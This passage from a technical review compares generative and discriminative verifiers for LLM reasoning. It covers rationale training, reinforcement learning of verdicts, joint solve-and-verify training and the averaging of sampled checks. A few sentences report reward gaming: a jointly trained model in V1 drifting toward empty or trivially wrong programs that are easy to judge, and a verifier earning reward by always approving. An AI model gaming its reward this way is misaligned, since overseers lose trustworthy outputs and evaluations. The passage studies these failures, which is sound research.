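Zhang and colleagues' main results, from August 2024, are increases in accuracy from 5% to 45.3% on the string tasks and from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K. The starting figures are the solver's accuracy with a single sample. The increases therefore reflect the whole process of sampling many solutions and having a rationale verifier pick one, and they are much larger than the contribution of the written checks alone. Measuring that contribution requires comparing the rationale verifier with a classifier that chooses among the same solutions.

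The classifier's scores appear only as points on a graph. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) read them off as the following percentages of problems solved.

| Task | Solver, one sample | Best-of-N, classifier | Best-of-N, rationale verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| String tasks (average of two), N = 32 | 5 | about 37.0 | 45.3 |
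| GSM8K, N = 16 | 73 | about 91.0 | 93.4 |

The classifier already achieves about four-fifths of the rise on the string tasks and nearly nine-tenths of it on GSM8K. Written checking adds about 8 points on the string tasks and 2.4 on GSM8K. GSM8K has roughly 1,300 test problems, so 2.4 points is about 30 problems, and the value read from the graph could easily be off by a few problems.

Zhang and colleagues also express the gain as a share of the gap between the classifier's score and pass@N, the score of a perfect verifier. A small gain can be a large share of that gap. The classifier scored 91 on GSM8K, so a perfect verifier could add at most 9 points, and the rationale verifier closed at least a quarter of the gap. On the string tasks, the rationale verifier nearly matched a perfect verifier, so most of the problems it got wrong had no correct answer among the 32 samples.

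On GSM8K the 9-billion-parameter rationale verifier also left almost nothing for voting to add. Weighted self-consistency raised the score only from 93.4% to 93.5%.

Liu and colleagues list the string tasks as in-distribution, meaning that the test problems resemble the training ones. That is true of GSM8K, but the string tests used longer lists than any in training. The larger gain therefore came on the tests that required more generalisation. The string tasks also had perfect rationales, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered more.

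### Why writing should help

The usual explanation for why writing out the checking helps is that checking takes several steps that depend on one another, a single pass through the model allows only limited computation, and writing out the steps allows more.

Some steps depend on earlier ones. The correct saving on the cable bill, for example, depends on the total for streaming, which depends on the price of the pair. But checking involves less of this dependence than solving, because a written solution already contains its intermediate results. A verifier can test whether $10 plus $8 is $18 without first working out either number. In the two string tasks, the program's questions hardly depend on one another.

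A single pass is limited because the network is a stack of layers, typically a few dozen in models of this size, and each layer works on the output of the one below. The model processes all the tokens of a problem and solution in parallel, so a longer solution brings more total computation. But the number of layers still limits the length of any chain of operations in which each needs the result of the last. A classifier has to produce its score within that limit. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as having to reason implicitly.

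Writing out the check removes the limit, because each new token takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use everything written so far. A 200-token check adds 200 sequential passes. Once the verifier has written "$16", later passes can use that number instead of computing it again.

This implies that a written check can carry out longer calculations than a single pass. But a classifier's mistakes may not come from running out of layers. A few dozen layers may well be enough for a short calculation such as taking 20% off two $10 subscriptions. A written check can also go wrong partway and carry the error into its verdict. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues present the idea that "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification" as a hypothesis.

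### Extra teaching or extra computation

The comparison with the classifier can't confirm this hypothesis, because the rationale verifier both did more computation on each solution and learned from much more information.

The classifier trained on one label per solution. The rationale verifier trained on the same label plus an explanation, up to several pages long, of which steps were right, which were wrong and what the correct working would have been. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than the Gemma models trained on these rationales, wrote them with access to a correct solution. Because the rationales assess individual steps, they work as rough process labels, which OpenAI had already found, in experiments on MATH, to improve a verifier that writes nothing. Like the direct generative verifier, the rationale verifier also trained on writing correct solutions.

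Some of Zhang and colleagues' results help separate the effect of training from the effect of computation. Giving Gemini a reference solution changed only the training text. The trained verifier worked the same way and used about the same computation per solution, but it was significantly better. Training on several rationales per solution gives even clearer evidence, because the verifier wrote only one check for each solution it scored. Training therefore accounts for part of the gain. Computation matters too, since averaging more checks from the same trained verifier raises its accuracy. But computation is not enough without the right training, as the Gemini judge wrote 32 checks per solution and still did worse than the trained verifier.

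It is unknown how much of the generative verifier's advantage comes from training on rationales and how much from writing them out when scoring. Researchers could train a model on the rationales and then have it score solutions without writing anything. If it kept most of its advantage over the classifier, training on the rationales would be the main cause. They could also train the classifier to predict the rationales as a side task. Zhang and colleagues report neither experiment.

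The quality of the text can matter a lot, especially for a small reward model. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained reward models on preference data with critiques added by other language models. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a reward model built on LLaMA-7B scored 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and only 43.1% with critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat. A 35-billion-parameter reward model was less sensitive, scoring 71.8% without critiques and 73.9% with the weak ones. A separate model also supplies critiques when the reward model is in use, so this study doesn't separate the effect of teaching from that of computation either.

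### A critique followed by a number

A verifier that writes out its checking can use a separate head to output its score, instead of expressing the score as the probability of a word. Critique-out-Loud, which Ankner and colleagues published in the same month as Zhang and colleagues' method, writes a critique of a response and then passes both the response and the critique to such a head. The model learns to imitate given critiques by next-token prediction, and the head learns from pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. *MM-RLHF* (2025) uses the same design for models that handle images as well as text.

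Verifiers can therefore differ in two independent ways, in whether they write a rationale and in how they give their score.

| | Score is a number from a classifier's head | Score is the probability of a word |
|---|---|---|
| **No rationale** | Discriminative verifier | Direct generative verifier (Zhang and colleagues) |
| **Rationale first** | Critique-out-Loud (Ankner and colleagues); *MM-RLHF* | Rationale verifier (Zhang and colleagues) |

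Whether a verifier scored answers with a number or a word made little difference without a rationale, but adding a rationale helped with both kinds of score. Zhang and colleagues found that the rationale verifier did substantially better than the direct one. Ankner and colleagues found that Critique-out-Loud picked the better of two responses on RewardBench more often than an ordinary classifier, by 4.65 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 5.84 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. It also did better at best-of-N on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat.

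The benefit therefore seems to come from the rationale, regardless of how the model gives its score. But in both studies, the models that wrote rationales had also learned from them, and the models they beat had not, so this evidence has the same confound.

Zhang and colleagues criticise Critique-out-Loud for training on critiques that came from a much more capable model and weren't filtered for correctness, which the researchers expect would produce poor checks on reasoning problems. They also object that the method can't train solving and verifying as a single next-token task, because its score comes from a separate head. Neither criticism shows that giving the verdict as a number is worse than giving it as a word once the rationale is written. Testing that would require training both kinds of verifier on the same rationales.

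The training text also has to be fairly detailed. The human annotators for *MM-RLHF* wrote short notes explaining their scores, but training the model to write such notes didn't significantly improve its performance. The researchers had to expand the notes into fuller explanations first.

Later comparisons on preference data are less favourable to written critiques. *Think Twice* (2025) compares many published reward models and finds that those that write a critique before scoring "do not consistently surpass scalar baselines". The best classifier in the comparison, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 95.1 on RewardBench, while a critique-writing model of the same size scored 93.3. On RMB, another preference benchmark, the classifier scored 70.5 and the critique-writing model 65.6. On RM-Bench, however, the classifier scored only 70.9, compared with 85.9 for a 14-billion-parameter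 model that reasons in two rounds. These models had different training data, so the comparison is better evidence of which finished models are good than of what writing contributes. Most of the tests also concern general preferences, where there may be no chain of calculations to check.

### Rewarding the right verdict

Imitation limits what a verifier can learn, because the verifier copies the habits of the model that wrote its rationales, including mistakes that got past the filters. It also requires those rationales to be written first. Zhang and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, and it has since become the usual way to train generative reward models on preference data.

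During training, the verifier samples its own group of rationales for each solution. Each rationale checks the solution and ends in a verdict, and it gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the solution's label and 0 if not. GRPO, a widely used algorithm which the *RRC* experiments used, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token of a rationale more probable if this adjusted reward is positive and less probable if it is negative. If six of eight rationales reach the right verdict, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right ones get +0.58 each and the wrong ones get −1.73. If all eight reach the same verdict, their adjusted rewards are all zero and the verifier learns nothing from that solution.

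This method needs only the labels that a classifier would use, with no written rationales, so it removes the largest part of the confound. If a classifier and a verifier start from the same model and learn from the same labels, and only the verifier writes out its checking, a gap in their performance can't come from a teacher's explanations.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) applies the method to maths. A single model solves a problem in steps and writes a critique after each one, with a justification and a mark of right or wrong. The individual steps have no labels, so the researchers reward the critique when its mark on the final answer is correct, which they check against the reference answer. A second reward goes to the solution for reaching the right answer, and a third is proportional to the share of steps with a well-formed critique. The critiques of earlier steps get no direct feedback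 on whether they are correct, but the researchers expect them to improve anyway because an early misjudgement tends to lead to a wrong mark at the end.

Rewarding a verifier for correct verdicts requires a good balance of right and wrong solutions. If 90% of the solutions are right, a verifier that always approves earns 90% of the possible reward without checking anything. Zhang and colleagues collected their solutions in advance, so they could make half of them right and half wrong. When the solver is also learning, the share of right solutions grows during training, and always approving earns more reward.

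Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues point out that the model has to write and score new rationales throughout training, so the compute needed is closer to that of training a solver by reinforcement learning than to that of ordinary fine-tuning. They find that reported training compute for models of similar size can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on the method.

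### Right verdicts from bad checks

A reward that depends only on the verdict has the same weakness as filtering by verdict, because a wrong rationale can still end in the right verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens. They asked models to critique pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people also explained their preferences, and to choose the better response in each pair. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each critique with the human explanation.

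Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its right choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a reasoning reward model for 44%. Some of these critiques were false, and others were true but petty. For example, one criticized the sombre tone of a message to a friend who had lost his job but did not mention the dismissive cheerfulness of the other message.

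These shares are approximate, because a critique that differs from one person's explanation may still be sound and because the comparison is sometimes wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared only the main points, it correctly judged 45 of 49 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand.

Wang and colleagues found almost no such mismatch when models solved problems from MATH. A maths problem has many possible answers, so it's hard to reach the right one through bad reasoning, whereas a choice between two responses can be right by luck half the time. A verifier for maths solutions also has only two possible answers, so the mismatch probably affects it too, though Wang and colleagues didn't measure that.

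Zhang and colleagues' examples include cases where the verifier reaches the right verdict but misses a mistake in the solution. One problem says that John was twice as old as Jim when Digimon came out 20 years ago and that John is now 28, and asks for Jim's age. The solution sets up a nonsensical equation and concludes that Jim is 44. The verifier accepts the equation and marks only the last line as wrong. It then solves the problem separately, correctly finds that Jim is 24, and rejects the solution. Missing the mistake does no harm in best-of-N, where only the score counts. It matters if someone uses the critique to correct the solution, or if training rewards the whole text because the final verdict was right.

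Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reward the critique as well as the verdict. A wrong verdict still earns 0, and a right one earns

$$R = 1 + \lambda\, R_{\text{process}}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique is similar enough to a human critique of the same responses and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. (Output in an invalid format earns −1.) A wrong verdict gets no credit for its critique because the critique behind it is almost always wrong too.

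The similarity is an F1 score, a standard measure of overlap between two lists. *EnGRICH* (2026), which evaluates several ways of training models to write critiques, gives a version of it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}$$

Here $a$ is the number of points in the model's critique, $h$ the number in the human critique, and $M$ the amount of matching between them. If the model makes four points, the human makes three, and two of them match, the score is 4/7, or 0.57, just above the threshold of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues use. Extra points that match nothing lower the score, which is useful in training because a reward based only on covering the human's points would encourage the model to list every objection it could think of.

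Asking another language model whether the critique is sound, without giving it a human critique to compare against, is simpler but worked much worse on the 49 hand-labelled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 36 of them, compared with 45 when it had the human critique, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini was right on 24, compared with 42. Judging a critique is itself a verification problem, and a human critique helps with it in much the same way as the reference solution helped Gemini write rationales for GSM8K.

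Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs when trained with the extra reward than when rewarded for the verdict alone. The advantage became steady after about 70 training steps. Few datasets contain human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for examples without them. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the verifier's critiques change as it learns. They report that this did about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

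*ConsistRM* (2026) uses no human critiques. It rewards critiques that are close in meaning to the others the model writes for the same example, on the theory that agreement is a sign of sound judgement. Performance fell when the researchers also rewarded the least typical half, which partly supports the theory. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, rewarding agreement would reinforce it.

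## Training one model to solve and to verify

A generative verifier learns by next-token prediction, and so does a solver, so one model can learn both tasks from a single mixed dataset. Zhang and colleagues train their verifiers this way by default, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{correct}})$$

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, summed over the tokens the model should write. $D_{\text{verify}}$ contains verification examples, with or without rationales, and $D_{\text{correct}}$ contains correct solutions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss on correct solutions counts, so at $\lambda = 0$ the model learns only to verify.

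A training batch contains both kinds of example, sometimes built from the same problem. Here is such a pair for the last-letter task:

| | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | The task: join the last letters of "Jacob, Vivian" | "Jacob -> b, Vivian -> n. The answer is: b n" |
| Verifying | The same task, the solution above and "Let's verify step by step" | A check of the answer's length and of each letter, then "Yes" |

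The loss is computed only on the text in the right-hand column. The model is therefore trained to write the solution in the solving example, but in the verifying example the solution is part of the input. Wrong solutions appear only in the input, so the model isn't trained to write them.

Zhang and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as controlling the mixture of the two kinds of data. If $\lambda = 1/4$ means one solving example for every four verifying ones, a batch of 64 has about 13 solving examples and 51 verifying ones. If each solution has 100 tokens and a direct verifier's verdict is one token, the batch contains about 1,300 tokens of solutions and 51 tokens of verdicts. If each verifying example instead has a 200-token rationale, the verifying text comes to more than 10,000 tokens. The same $\lambda$ can therefore give very different proportions of solving and verifying tokens, depending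 on whether the verifier writes a rationale.

### What each task does for the other

Zhang and colleagues compared their default training with training at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves out the solutions. Learning to write solutions improved both the direct and the rationale verifiers on every task.

Training on too many solutions made verification worse. One simple reason is that, in a run of fixed length, every extra solving example replaces a verifying one. For a 7-billion-parameter Gemma verifier on GSM8K, intermediate values of $\lambda$ worked best. The values chosen were 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for the string tasks. The comparison of $\lambda$ values used GSM8K's test problems, so if it also guided the choice of $\lambda$, the gain from joint training is probably a little overstated.

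Learning to verify also seemed to make the model a better solver. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on correct solutions alone and another on correct solutions plus verification rationales, then compared their pass@N. The second model did better, and it gained more on the string tasks than on GSM8K. The researchers attributed the difference in gains to the rationales, which were perfect for the string tasks but sometimes wrong for GSM8K. They think learning to check solutions can deepen a model's understanding of how to write them.

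Pass@N is a weak test of that idea because it increases with the variety of a solver's answers as well as with its skill. A solver that always gets half the problems right and never the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@32 of 50%. Another solver that gets every problem right in a fifth of its samples has a pass@1 of only 20%, but a pass@32 of 99.9%.

Fine-tuning on solutions can reduce the variety of a model's answers, so Cobbe and colleagues trained their solver only briefly. With longer training, its accuracy with a single answer (pass@1) kept rising while its pass@100 fell sharply. Mixing in verification examples might protect variety simply by diluting the solutions in the training data. Comparing pass@1 with and without those examples would help distinguish this effect from better solving.

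### Why solutions might help a verifier

The most appealing explanation is that solving and verifying use the same skill. A model that can work out the correct saving on the cable bill can compare it with the candidate's answer, and the rationale verifiers visibly do this when they fill in their own "Expected Answer".

The solutions are also more text from the same domain, so they might teach the verifier how people phrase word problems and how solvers lay out their working, even if it gets no better at solving. Cobbe and colleagues explain a similar gain by arguing that a verifier that better understands the language of solutions should be better at telling them apart.

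Or the solutions might act as regularisation, stopping the model from fitting accidental features of its training labels. Having to keep writing sensible text limits how much fine-tuning can change the backbone, and almost any text might serve this purpose.

Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes all three benefits, so Zhang and colleagues' comparison can't separate their effects. A better experiment would replace the correct solutions with other text. Unrelated text would keep only the regularisation. Wrong solutions to the same problems would keep the regularisation, vocabulary and layout, but remove most of what could teach the model to solve. Zhang and colleagues report neither test, but a similar test to the one with unrelated text exists for classifiers.

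### Giving a classifier text to write

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, gave a reward model two heads on one backbone. One head outputs a score and learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other is the original language-model head, which keeps learning to write text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{BT} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

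The default version uses the preferred response from each pair as the text, and another version uses a general mixture of web pages, scientific papers and books. The table shows the percentage of pairs that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model ranked correctly. Unified-Feedback is the source of the training data, and the other two tests use different prompts and responses.

| Training pairs | Extra text | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
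|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | none | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | preferred responses | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | general text | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| 40,000 | none | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | preferred responses | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 40,000 | general text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |

With 400,000 pairs, general text worked about as well as the preferred responses, which suggests that the gain comes from regularisation. With 40,000 pairs, general text gave half the gain of the preferred responses on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench, so the preferred responses sometimes help more. These results are for chat preferences, but a correct maths solution contains a method for getting the answer, so a skill shared by solving and verifying could easily matter more in maths.

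Yang and colleagues think the text loss helps because a new score head starts with random weights, and training it distorts useful representations in the backbone. With only 8,000 training pairs, a classifier with a frozen backbone scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, while a fully trained one scored 65.1%. Adding the text loss raised the fully trained classifier's score to 71.9%. A direct generative verifier has no random head, so this distortion can't explain why training on solutions helped Zhang and colleagues' verifiers, but the solutions could have helped by reducing overfitting to the labels.

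Classifiers are also sensitive to the value of $\alpha$. Yang and colleagues used 0.01 by default and found that 0.1 gave worse results on the two unfamiliar tests.

Researchers have also trained maths classifiers to generate text since at least 2021. That year, Cobbe and colleagues trained their GSM8K verifiers on equal amounts of verification data and solution text, and called adding the text "a strict improvement". If Zhang and colleagues had also trained the classifier in their comparison to generate solutions, it might well have performed as well as their direct generative verifier.

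So joint training isn't exclusive to generative verifiers. They differ in using one output head and one loss for both solving and verifying, which leaves one model to deploy. Yang and colleagues' reward model needs a separate score head, and they use its text head only in training.

This distinction is not entirely sharp, because Cobbe and colleagues' verifier could in principle have served as the solver too. It took its score from the logit of a special token, shifted and scaled by two learned numbers, and left the other tokens free for writing text. They kept two models so that they could stop training the solver before it overfitted. A classifier of this kind still reserves a token for its score, whereas a generative verifier gives its verdict in ordinary words and can first write out its check of the answer.

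Using one model to solve and verify takes less memory than using two, which may leave room for a larger solver. It also saves computation when the model scores its own solution directly, because the model can reuse its computation for the problem and solution and process only the short question at the end.

### Joint training by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes joint training cheaper, since a solver in training already produces a large supply of solutions marked right or wrong. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, used these solutions to train a verifier in the same model. They maximised

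$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{RL} + \mu\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{verify}}$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{RL}$ rewards correct solutions and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{verify}}$ is the average log-probability of the right "Yes" or "No". The verifier is a direct one, with no rationale. (Sareen and colleagues call the weight $\lambda$, but it multiplies the verification term, whereas Zhang and colleagues' $\lambda$ multiplies the solving term.)

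The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on MATH. With 512 samples per problem and weighted voting, the joint model was 4% more accurate on the 500-problem test set than a model trained only to solve, and up to 32 times more sample-efficient. But the solving-only model had to judge its own answers without being trained to do so. These figures therefore show the benefit of training a verifier, but don't isolate the benefit of using the same model to solve and verify.

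A better test of sharing is to train a separate verifier on the solutions saved from the same run. The separate verifier was about as accurate as the joint one. Sharing a model therefore saved memory without much loss of accuracy, but the joint verifier showed no sign of having become more accurate by learning to solve.

The effect of verification training on solving depended on the algorithm. With leave-one-out PPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem, verification training improved pass@1 at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At the smaller size, solving accuracy was highest with $\mu$ around 1. With GRPO, raising $\mu$ increased verification accuracy from about 50%, which is chance on a balanced set, to about 80%, but solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. Sareen and colleagues don't explain why the algorithms differed.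 The GRPO result shows that verification training can seriously harm solving, even though the two tasks share a vocabulary and a format.

They also tried leave-one-out PPO with a separate classification or regression head on the solver. Both versions did worse than the generative one at both solving and verifying. This comparison supports a single output head better than any of Zhang and colleagues' results do, because all the models here learned both tasks.

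### Rewarding verdicts as well as answers

Sareen and colleagues trained the model to give verdicts by ordinary next-token prediction. Many other methods use rewards instead. The model writes a solution, is given that solution with a prompt to check it, and receives one reward for a correct answer and another for a correct verdict. *FABSVer* (2026) describes this as the usual design, and *Trust, But Verify* (2025) is an early example.

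In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps with GRPO, rewarding only answers in some runs and only verdicts in others. For verification, they balanced right and wrong solutions and left out problems that the model never solved.

Training the models to solve problems did not reliably improve their verification. On solutions written by another model, verification accuracy barely changed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (45.6% to 46.0%), fell for the 3-billion model (59.8% to 55.2%), and rose for the 7-billion model (64.5% to 68.8%). Training on verdicts raised accuracy for all three, to 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5% respectively.

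However, models trained to verify answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests with a single answer per problem, and includes three ways of combining the rewards.

| Reward during training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Verdicts only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
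| Verdicts first, then answers | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

There are two reasons to expect the result in the second row. The reference answers used to grade solutions also determine whether verdicts are right, so a model trained on verdicts still learns which answers are correct. A model can also judge a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the answers. When it does, rewarding good verdicts also rewards good solving.

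The answers-only runs may also have been a weak baseline, at least at the smallest size. With a majority vote over 32 samples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 52.2% of the MATH test problems before any of this training, 54.2% after training on answers and 55.2% after training on verdicts. Training on answers added only two points, so training on verdicts needed only a small gain to match it. There is a hint of the same weakness in the fourth row, where 400 steps of rewarding verdicts followed by 600 steps of rewarding answers gave almost the same result as rewarding verdicts throughout.

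Another of their experiments is better evidence that solving and verifying share a skill. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions, then asked the models to continue from there. The model trained on verdicts recovered significantly more often than the original model or the one trained on answers, which barely improved on the original. The model trained on verdicts had apparently learned to notice errors while solving a problem. Its solutions were also much shorter, averaging about 1,150 tokens at the 7-billion-parameter size, compared with 4,460 for the model trained on answers.

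Combining the rewards in every step, the most obvious kind of joint training, did worst of the combined methods at all three model sizes. At 7 billion parameters it did worse than rewarding answers alone, mostly because of lower scores on two small contest sets, though accuracy on MATH rose. Alternating between the tasks did best at all three sizes, but it beat answers-only training by only 0.9 to 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues tested only maths and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the lead would hold for much larger models.

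*$V_1$* (2026) extends joint training to code. One model writes several programs for each problem and learns to score them in pairs. This improved pass@1 over reinforcement learning on solving alone. But when some training pairs consisted of two wrong programs, the solver could drift towards empty or trivially wrong output, because such output is very easy to judge and the same model is rewarded for judging it correctly.

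A solver can get some of the benefit of verification from a separate model. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a solver revises its answer over several rounds using feedback from a separate, frozen verifier, and training rewards only the correctness of the final version. Training also improved the solver's first attempts, even with no verifier present, although it could have taught the solver to rely on feedback to fix poor first attempts.

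### Shared blind spots

The main worry about using one model for both tasks is that, as a verifier, it may approve the mistakes it tends to make as a solver. A model that overlooks the word "each" when it works out the cable bill may overlook it again when it checks the result.

Some evidence for this comes from models trained only to solve. *FABSVer* cites several papers from 2025 for the claim that models trained by reinforcement learning often judge their own solutions correct even when the solutions are fundamentally wrong. Chen and colleagues' results only partly agree. Training on solving left the smallest model's ability to verify almost unchanged and made it worse at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it helped nearly as much as training on verdicts did.

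Joint training counteracts this problem by showing the model its own wrong solutions, labeled "No", and updating those examples as the solver changes. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier while the solver kept training lowered results on all five benchmarks, and the verifier's error rate rose. Updating both gave the best results. But labels can only correct blind spots that show up on the training problems, so they don't teach the verifier to catch a misreading that first appears in a test problem.

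Zhang and colleagues' maths results provide little evidence about this risk, because Gemini wrote the GSM8K solutions and Gemma models verified them. Even the jointly trained verifiers were judging another model's work. The solver and verifier started from the same model only on the string tasks, where the program's perfect rationales made shared mistakes less likely.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier worked slightly better when it started from the fine-tuned solver than from the original pre-trained model. Familiarity with the solver's writing seems to have helped more than any added blind spots hurt. Both versions had the same pre-training, however, so they may have shared any blind spots that came from it. The same could be true of Sareen and colleagues' joint and separate verifiers, if both started from the same Qwen model.

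A more direct test would be to train a second verifier of similar size, from an unrelated model family, on the same labelled solutions. The worry would be justified if the joint verifier accepted many more of its own solver's mistakes than the unrelated verifier did, but not more of other solvers' mistakes. Sampling more checks from the joint verifier can't replace this test, because averaging doesn't remove a misreading that recurs in every check.

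## Averaging several checks, and the errors that remain

A rationale verifier samples its checks, so it can catch a mistake in one check and miss it in the next. Zhang and colleagues reduce this element of luck by sampling $K$ rationales $v_1, \dots, v_K$ for the same solution and averaging the probabilities of "Yes":

$$r_K(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v_i, I)$$

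Averaging the probabilities from several checks is sometimes called majority voting, but a majority vote would count verdicts, and the two methods can rank solutions differently. Suppose five checks of one solution give probabilities of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05, while all five checks of another give 0.45. The first solution gets three "Yes" verdicts and the second gets none, but the second has the higher average (0.45 against 0.35). Rationale averaging also differs from self-consistency, which counts how many solutions reach the same final answer. Averaging needs only one solution, so it works for proofs too.

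Running a classifier again on the same text adds nothing, because it outputs the same score. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that discriminative verifiers can't use extra computation in this way. That is true of a single classifier, but a researcher could train several, with different random starts or different samples of the data, and average their scores. This would reduce some of the random variation from training, whereas averaging rationales reduces the variation from sampling one trained model. Each extra classifier needs its own training run and memory, though scoring with it takes little computation. Classifiers with the same pre-training and labels would probably still share many mistakes.

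### Errors that average out and errors that don't

If each check errs independently with probability 0.3, a majority of five errs only when at least three of them do:

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.3^{\,j}\, 0.7^{\,5-j} \approx 0.16$$

With 25 checks the figure drops below 2%. But suppose each check has a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong solution. A majority vote of five checks then accepts it 84% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 accepts it 98% of the time. More checks bring the average closer to the score the verifier would give after an unlimited number of checks, but that score can itself be wrong.

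In practice, some wrong solutions pass checks more often than others. Suppose 80% of wrong solutions each pass 20% of checks, and the other 20% each pass 70%. A single check then accepts 30% of wrong solutions, the same error rate as in the first example. A majority vote over five checks accepts 21%. With an unlimited number of checks, the majority vote accepts 20%, which is every solution in the group that passes 70% of checks.

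The variance of the average shows the same thing. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one check's score over all the wrong solutions, and $\rho$ the correlation between two checks of the same solution. The sum of $K$ scores has $K$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $K^2$ gives

$$\text{Var}(r_K) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, but the first does not change. The verifier samples its checks of any one solution independently, so the checks are correlated only because some solutions are more deceptive than others. In the mixture above, if each check counts as 0 or 1, $\sigma^2$ is 0.21 and the variance between solutions is 0.04, so $\rho$ is about 0.19. Unlimited checks then reduce the variance only about as much as five independent checks would. If $\rho$ were 1, every check of a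 solution would give the same result, just as a classifier gives the same score each time it is run on that solution.

The formula also shows why the first few checks help most. The second check removes half of the variance that averaging can remove, and after 32 checks only 1/32 of it is left.

Using different models as judges doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers on the 500-problem MATH test set fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. If the judges erred independently, each would have to accept about 60% of wrong answers to produce that result.

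More checks can even make a majority verdict worse. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of right and wrong solutions that a majority of $k$ checks accepts. Iyengar shows that the accepted solutions contain a larger share of wrong ones with $k$ checks than with one check exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

For example, suppose half the solutions are right and each of these passes 90% of its checks. Among the wrong solutions, 40% pass 60% of their checks and the rest pass 10%. A single check accepts 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, so 75% of the solutions it accepts are right. A majority vote over unlimited checks accepts every right solution but also 40% of the wrong ones, so the share of accepted solutions that are right falls to 71%. Iyengar found that real LLM judges met this condition on MATH but not on GPQA.

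In this example, reducing the checks to a single verdict causes the harm. The averages are 0.9 for right solutions and at most 0.6 for wrong ones, so ranking by the average would put every right solution above every wrong one. This is a good reason to use the average in best-of-N.

### How much extra checks help in practice

Zhang and colleagues usually average 32 checks. On GSM8K, however, Gemma verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters selected better answers by averaging two sampled checks than by using a single check written by greedy decoding. Accuracy kept rising with more checks.

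They used the Gemini judge's majority verdict instead of an average. If they ranked solutions by that verdict alone, each solution could get only one of two scores, and many must have tied. These ties could explain some of the judge's disadvantage against the trained verifiers.

The most detailed measurements come from a much stronger verifier. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a model at ByteDance to reason at length about a solution and then output 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. According to Montgomery and colleagues, they started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which also generated the training solutions. They trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

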